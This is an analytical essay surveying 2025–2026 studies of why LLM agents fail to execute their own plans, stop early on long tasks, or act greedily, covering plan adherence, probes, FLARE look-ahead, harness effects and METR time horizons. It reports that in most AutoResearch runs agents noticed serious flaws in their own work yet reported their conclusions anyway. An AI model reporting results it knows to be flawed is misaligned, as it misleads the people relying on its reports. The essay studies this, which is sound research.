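*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow the plans they state. Three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, each chose a style of planning and wrote a plan. An ordinary agent running on the same model then received the plan in its prompt and picked one action at a time. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

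The agents followed 12% to 45% of their plans on simulated household tasks, software repairs and one of two web-browsing tests. They did better on the other browsing test, though the paper gives conflicting figures for it. On the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. As in Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests, the decline is steeper than a constant error rate per step would produce.

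These percentages are rough because people don't agree on what counts as keeping to a plan. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with them was about as weak.

Dropping a plan can also be sensible. An agent that planned to look for a mug in the cupboard should skip that step if it sees the mug on the table. Agents running on DeepSeek completed 48% of the household tasks but kept to only 27% of their plans, so at least about a fifth of the runs succeeded without following the plan. Another language model rated the quality of the plans, and its ratings were only weakly related to success.

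Oota and colleagues then replaced the ordinary agent with software that forced the model to follow the structure of its chosen style. DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48% to 72%, and Gemma's rose from 15% to 56%, but DeepSeek didn't improve on the second browsing test. The paper's headline rise to 92% on the household tasks comes from using one style for every task. That style carries out several plans and picks the best result, so it gets more attempts than the ordinary agent. The researchers also tested the ordinary agent with three attempts and the same method of choosing the best result. It still did worse, so extra attempts explain only part of the gain.

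The models' choices of style worked no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks, which suggests that each model had general preferences and hardly adapted its choices to what a particular task needed.

### A greedy habit

One explanation for the gap is that models tend to take whatever looks best at the moment, even when they have worked out something better. The bandit results fit this well. Gemma mostly erred by choosing familiar buttons, whereas a model that had merely lost track of its calculation should have made more varied mistakes. It explored more when the options were labeled with numbers, and a small extra reward made the smaller model explore more too. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models given only the broad goal often settled early on a poor option, which suggests that they didn't recognize the need to explore unless the prompt mentioned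 it.

Greed explains the stock game less well. Claude's decision to stop ordering saved money in the short run, but DeepSeek paid heavily in advance for protection it didn't need. A habit of taking the immediate gain would not produce both errors.

### A conclusion that doesn't reach the action

Another possibility is that the model reaches the right conclusion but can't act on it. The dropped plans are the best evidence for this, because agents dropped longer plans far more often and usually did better when software made them follow a structure. As in the block test, though, help with organizing the work may have supplied an ability the agents lacked.

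Experiments on networks' internals support this. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B while the model read descriptions of medical cases. Given one hazardous case and one harmless one, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The two percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the gap. The model also never stated the hazards it missed, so the information was lost before it became a conclusion. Deb and Krishnan cite related work by Cheng and colleagues on tool use, in which the signals for needing a tool and for using one diverge in the network's later layers.

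*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) reports that training models to reason nearly closed the gap between judgment and action on tasks that required an external tool. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B often judged correctly that it needed a tool and then failed to act correctly. These cases outnumbered those in which it misjudged the need but acted correctly by 43 percentage points, compared with 2 points in the reasoning version. This suggests that models in general can act on their conclusions, since training them to reason should not help much if they couldn't. However, every task needed a tool, so a model that always used one would also have shown no such gap.

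Schmied and colleagues also trained the smallest Gemma model to imitate UCB. It then played about as well as the rule, whether or not the training examples included the calculations. Even a small network can therefore act on the rule, although the training may have added that ability.

### Reasoning that never drove the choice

The written reasoning might also not have influenced the choice. Gemma's instructions required it to compute the scores, so it could have computed them and then chosen in its usual way. The smallest Gemma model may have done this. When one button appeared many times in its history, it chose that button 96% of the time, even when another had given higher rewards. In the stock game, the models had to give reasons for every order, and they could easily have been justifying choices they had already made.

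Researchers can test this by changing a model's reasoning and checking whether its action changes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, the model from Arghal and colleagues' grid tests. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers also interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. The choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model announced a decision in words, its choice had almost always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier.

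The model had therefore usually made its choice before announcing it, but at least in this model, the reasoning before the announcement influenced that choice. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's move followed the inserted text. Editing the network's activations had much less effect.

Okcu and colleagues also estimated how far the model's moves fell short of the best moves given its own beliefs and preferences. They inferred the beliefs with a probe and the preferences from the model's past moves. The shortfall dropped from 0.47 without reasoning to 0.27 with it, which again suggests that reasoning helps the model act on what it knows. The measure is crude because the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

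A greedy habit is probably the best explanation for Gemma's choices in the bandit test, but those results alone can't rule out that its calculations had no effect on what it chose. Researchers could help settle this by changing one score in a finished calculation so that a different button scored highest. If the model then pressed that button, the calculation was guiding its choice. If it kept pressing the familiar one, the habit could still be overriding a calculation that the model had taken into account. Researchers would therefore also have to repeat the test after every button had been tried, when a preference for familiar buttons would no longer affect the choice.

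## Agents that stop early on long tasks

The bandit and stock games ended after a fixed number of turns, whatever the model did. In most real work, an agent has to decide when it has finished. Many agents stop too soon, as some models did when writing out long puzzle solutions. An agent that stops early may not know how to continue, may wrongly believe it has finished, or may be waiting for a person to reply. It may also be unable to compare the consequences of stopping and continuing.

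### Building a library from a description

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to write a whole Python library, starting from an empty folder and a document describing the library. The 104 tasks come from real open-source projects with 300 to 120,000 lines of code. The documents average about 18,800 tokens and list the expected files and the functions to write. The agents could take as many turns as they liked, but nobody answered their questions. Once an agent stopped, the researchers scored its library by the share of the original project's tests it passed. The agent had not seen these tests.

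The researchers distinguish two ways agents stop early. In early termination, the agent uses a "finish" command after fewer than 100 turns. In non-finish, it never uses the command, either because it stops to wait for a reply or because the session times out.

| Model | Early termination | Non-finish | Average turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |
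| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |

GPT-5 often did part of the work and then asked whether to proceed. Ding and colleagues think its developer trained it to work alongside a person, which would make asking sensible in ordinary use but disastrous in this test.

Both definitions are crude. A good agent might complete a small library in 60 turns and still count as terminating early. An agent that did all the work but ended with a message instead of the command would count as not finishing. Timeouts probably explain few of the GPT-5 runs counted as not finishing, since its longest run took 165 turns and some other models ran for more than 800.

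The scores suggest that stopping early hurt GPT-5's results more than Qwen's. GPT-5 passed nearly as many tests as Kimi K2 (22.7%) in less than a third of the turns, so it could probably have passed more by continuing. The version of Qwen3-235B that doesn't write a long chain of thought took three times as many turns as the Thinking version but passed only 17.9% of tests. The two versions also differ in training, but the small gain suggests that a lack of turns was not Qwen's main problem.

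Ding and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Thinking doesn't run its code because its own reasoning convinces it that the code works. They did not test this idea, and overconfidence can't easily explain why the model also failed to declare itself finished in 46% of tasks. GPT-5 used 14.5% of its tool calls on a to-do list, a larger share than any other model, so its problem was not a failure to write a plan. Qwen3-Thinking never used the list.

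The researchers also limited Claude Sonnet 4.5's turns. Its score rose steadily as they raised the limit from 50 to 200, then levelled off. GPT-5 usually stopped in the range where more turns still helped Claude. Even with no limit, Claude passed only about 40% of the tests, so persistence alone is far from enough to complete these tasks. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

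### A research project that ended after 65 seconds

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied much newer agents on 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields. Most tasks came from published papers. The agent was told what was already known and what was puzzling about it, but not the paper's solution. It then had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it without human help. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs.

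An agent based on Claude Opus 5 read the logs and files from each run and looked for 45 kinds of failure. It identified premature termination in 129 runs (16.1%) and found weaker signs of it in another 108. Premature termination was only the 33rd most common failure. In 82.5% of runs, the agent being evaluated noticed a serious flaw in its own work and reported its conclusion anyway, which is another knowing-doing gap.

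These rates are approximate. The judging agent agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs (0.75, where 1 is perfect). But Fei and colleagues are less confident in its verdicts about an agent's reasoning, and they count premature termination as one of these.

In one reported run, Qwen3.7-Max wrote down a hypothesis, rejected an alternative and described what would prove the hypothesis wrong. It then wrote that it was stopping and added, "Ready for your next instruction." The run lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The model scored zero because it had written no experiment code and left its results file empty.

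Fei and colleagues define premature termination as giving up at the first sign of trouble, but the model had run into no trouble in this run. It seems to have treated the end of the first stage as the end of its turn in a conversation. In another run, the same model started training forecasting models in the background and asked the user what to focus on next. Nobody replied, and the harness shut the job down. The researchers classify that run as a failure to understand the environment, although the two stops look similar.

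An agent can also stop early because it relies too much on its harness. Claude Sonnet 5 started a long training job on a medical task, then ended its turn after a tool returned a message that the harness would wake it later. The session closed first, which destroyed the unfinished job. The agent had a plan for continuing and had carefully measured how long training would take, so the failure did not come from a lack of planning or a tendency to give up.

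Agents that keep working can still fail to produce a useful result. On the task that Qwen3.7-Max abandoned after 65 seconds, Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers over 12 seasons and wrote a complete paper comparing private intermediaries with cooperatives. But it had set cooperatives to pay more reliably, so the results mostly reflected that assumption. On another task, Qwen3.7-Max got a usable result, decided that its measure was flawed and began rebuilding the simulation. It ran for nearly 27 minutes without delivering anything.

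Fei and colleagues argue that the underlying weakness lies in the models, because the same failures appear in all eight combinations. Their design gives limited support for this. Six of the models ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in a different harness. Because no model ran in more than one harness, the study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. The researchers also gave every run a fixed budget of time and tokens, which they accept may have contributed to early stopping. They did not test whether a better harness would help.

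### The argument that reasoning is greedy

Another explanation is that agents cannot compare long-term consequences, so no amount of persistence would make them plan well. One of Fei and colleagues' cases could be an example. An agent was scored on its average result across six problems, and it correctly identified that one result, at −12.1, was lowering the average. After one failed attempt to improve that result, it spent its remaining effort on a problem where it was already ahead, raising that result from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by only 0.07, whereas halving the worst deficit would have raised it by about 1. However, the agent may have had a reason for switching, since it had concluded that the available data limited its result on the worst problem.

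Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy. In each state s, the model picks the action a with the highest immediate score:

choice(s) = argmax_a u(s, a)

The score u reflects how good the next step looks, but not what it leads to. Suppose action A scores 1 and leads to no reward, while action B scores 0 but leads to a reward of 100 on the following step. A greedy agent picks A and misses the reward. That reward could be any size, so there is no limit to how much a greedy policy can lose.

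Keeping several options open doesn't remove the problem. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial plans. If it keeps three and four dead ends score higher than B, it discards B before reaching the reward. An agent that looks one step past each action finds the reward of 100 and picks B.

Looking ahead has limits of its own, as the paper also proves. If an agent looks k steps past each action and every reward lies just beyond that point, then over a task of H steps it can miss this many rewards:

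⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With H = 13 and k = 2, the agent can miss four.

### What look-ahead added

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the argument mainly on questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links people, places and other things. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent follows one link from the film to the director and another from the director to a city. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

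Their remedy, called FLARE, adds a search around the model. For each decision it works like this:

1. The model proposes a small number of possible actions.
2. The software follows these actions and their possible continuations, by default up to three steps ahead.
3. A language model compares the resulting paths and scores each one as a whole.
4. The software uses the scores to update its estimate of every action along each path.
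5. The agent takes the first action with the highest estimate, then repeats the process from its new position.

The researchers compared FLARE with three other ways of choosing actions, using two Llama models and two versions of GPT-4o in two agent frameworks. The first three columns show average accuracy on three sets of questions. The last two columns show how often the agent chose an attractive dead end at its first step, and how often it recovered after its first mistake.

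| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose dead end | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short look-ahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Llama 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o, which chose one step at a time, in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the sixth. In a separate test, the researchers forced the first action. All the methods they compared did about equally well when that action was correct, and all failed when it was a dead end. This is strong evidence that bad first choices caused many of the failures on these questions.

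The experiments show that look-ahead is better than judging each step by itself, but not that a chain of thought always judges steps that way. A model can write out what would happen after each of two actions and choose between them, which is look-ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro rivalled classical planners without external search, so at least some reasoning models can make long plans by themselves. The graph experiments used older models that don't reason at length.

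The results in ALFWorld, a simulated household, also weaken Wang, Wu and colleagues' claim that agents need an external search. An agent that reasoned before each action completed 61.3% of tasks, and the same agent with FLARE completed 77.8%. But a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting completed 77.4% without FLARE. Training may have taught that model to look ahead, or it may have taught it which actions usually work in a household.

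The greedy account might extend to early stopping. Declaring a job finished looks good immediately, while the failed tests come later. An agent that compared finishing now with checking its code first might keep working. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 worked on the library tasks in the same harness, and neither had an external search. One failed to finish 84.5% of its tasks and the other 1.9%, so the absence of a search can't explain the difference. Look-ahead mostly fixed bad early choices, but Wang, Wu and colleagues report that agents with FLARE still got stuck in loops or stopped before reaching an answer.

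### One model, two harnesses, two scores

The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games, all solvable by people, in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model has available as it works.

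The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score, 99.9%, also matters for judging ability, because someone who saw only the lower one might conclude that the model could not work out the remaining games. If OpenAI's features mainly help the model keep track of what it has already learned, then the model could work out the rules, and the standard harness hindered it. If the features do more than that, the 99.9% measures the combined ability of the model and the features. The two scores alone don't show which features made the difference, or whether the failures in the standard harness involved stopping early.

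By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed between 39.2% and 40.2% of the tests on the library tasks in each of three harnesses. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more than the harness. Their experience with Gemini 3 Pro suggests otherwise, because the model got stuck in loops so often in their main harness that they had to test it in another. They also ran GPT-5 in only one harness, and one that replied to its questions might have changed its score substantially.

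### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model usually fails at it. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has models attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to their successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If h were 12 hours and β were 0.6, the model would complete about 77% of three-hour tasks and 23% of 48-hour tasks. The 12 hours refers to how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish it much faster.

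METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave time horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. METR also described its June figures, including one for GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. The latest figure that seems reasonably dependable is therefore the one for Claude Opus 4.6. METR does not appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

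These figures show that some agents can handle long tasks, but not why an agent fails when it does. Suppose one model would complete 80% of eight-hour tasks if it always kept going, but it stops early on 40% of them and so succeeds on only 48%. Another model never stops early, but its work is correct only 48% of the time. The two get the same score, though the first may need only a reminder to keep going and the second needs better skills. A rise in the horizon from one model to the next is just as ambiguous, because developers may have made the newer model more capable, more persistent or both.

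To distinguish inability from disinclination, researchers would have to record how each failed run ended. They could then resume the runs that the agent itself had ended and count how many it completed.

### What a cheap fix would show

The simplest fix for GPT-5's behaviour on the library tasks would be to answer each of its questions automatically, saying that no user is available and that it should continue until the work is complete. The message would be the same for every task and would contain nothing about Python or the library, so if GPT-5 then passed many more tests, it must already have been able to do the extra work. If it took more turns but passed no more tests, it lacked the ability to do that work, and its early stops had made this hard to see. Researchers would therefore need to measure the quality of the work as well as how often the agent finished.

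If a reminder failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the wording might have been as vague as "Really go for it" in the block test. A reminder could also do harm by leading an agent to keep rebuilding work that was already good enough, as Qwen3.7-Max did with its simulation.

The effect of a checklist depends on what it contains. An item such as "Run the code and compare it with the specification before finishing" applies to any library, and an agent that improves after reading it could probably already do both. A list of the modules to write, in the right order, gives the agent part of the plan. The documents in *NL2Repo-Bench* already provide some of this by listing the files and functions, so GPT-5 had much of a plan from the start. This makes it less likely that the model stopped because it could not work out what to do next.

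Ding and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 more help by showing it all the tests in advance. The share of tests it passed rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. The gain could have come from having a clear sign of when it had finished, or from seeing details of the required behaviour that it might otherwise have missed. Telling the agent only how many tests still failed would give it that sign while revealing very little about the required behaviour, so comparing the two conditions would show how much each kind of help contributed.

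A harness can also stop an agent from finishing. Fei and colleagues suggest that if an agent reviews its own result and judges it uninterpretable, the system could reject the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. The agent has already found the flaw, so this would only make it act on what it knows. They contrast this with an agent that never considers a second hypothesis. In that case the harness has nothing to enforce, and if it suggested the hypothesis, it would be supplying the idea the agent lacked.

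FLARE falls between these cases. The model proposes the actions and a language model judges the outcomes, so most of the knowledge comes from models. But the software decides which futures to explore, stores the results and uses them to evaluate the first step. An agent that succeeds only with this help can do the parts of planning but can't organize them, much like the models that could solve every part of a route but not the whole. To find out whether the model can learn from this help, researchers could train it on its successful runs, then test it on unfamiliar tasks without the search.
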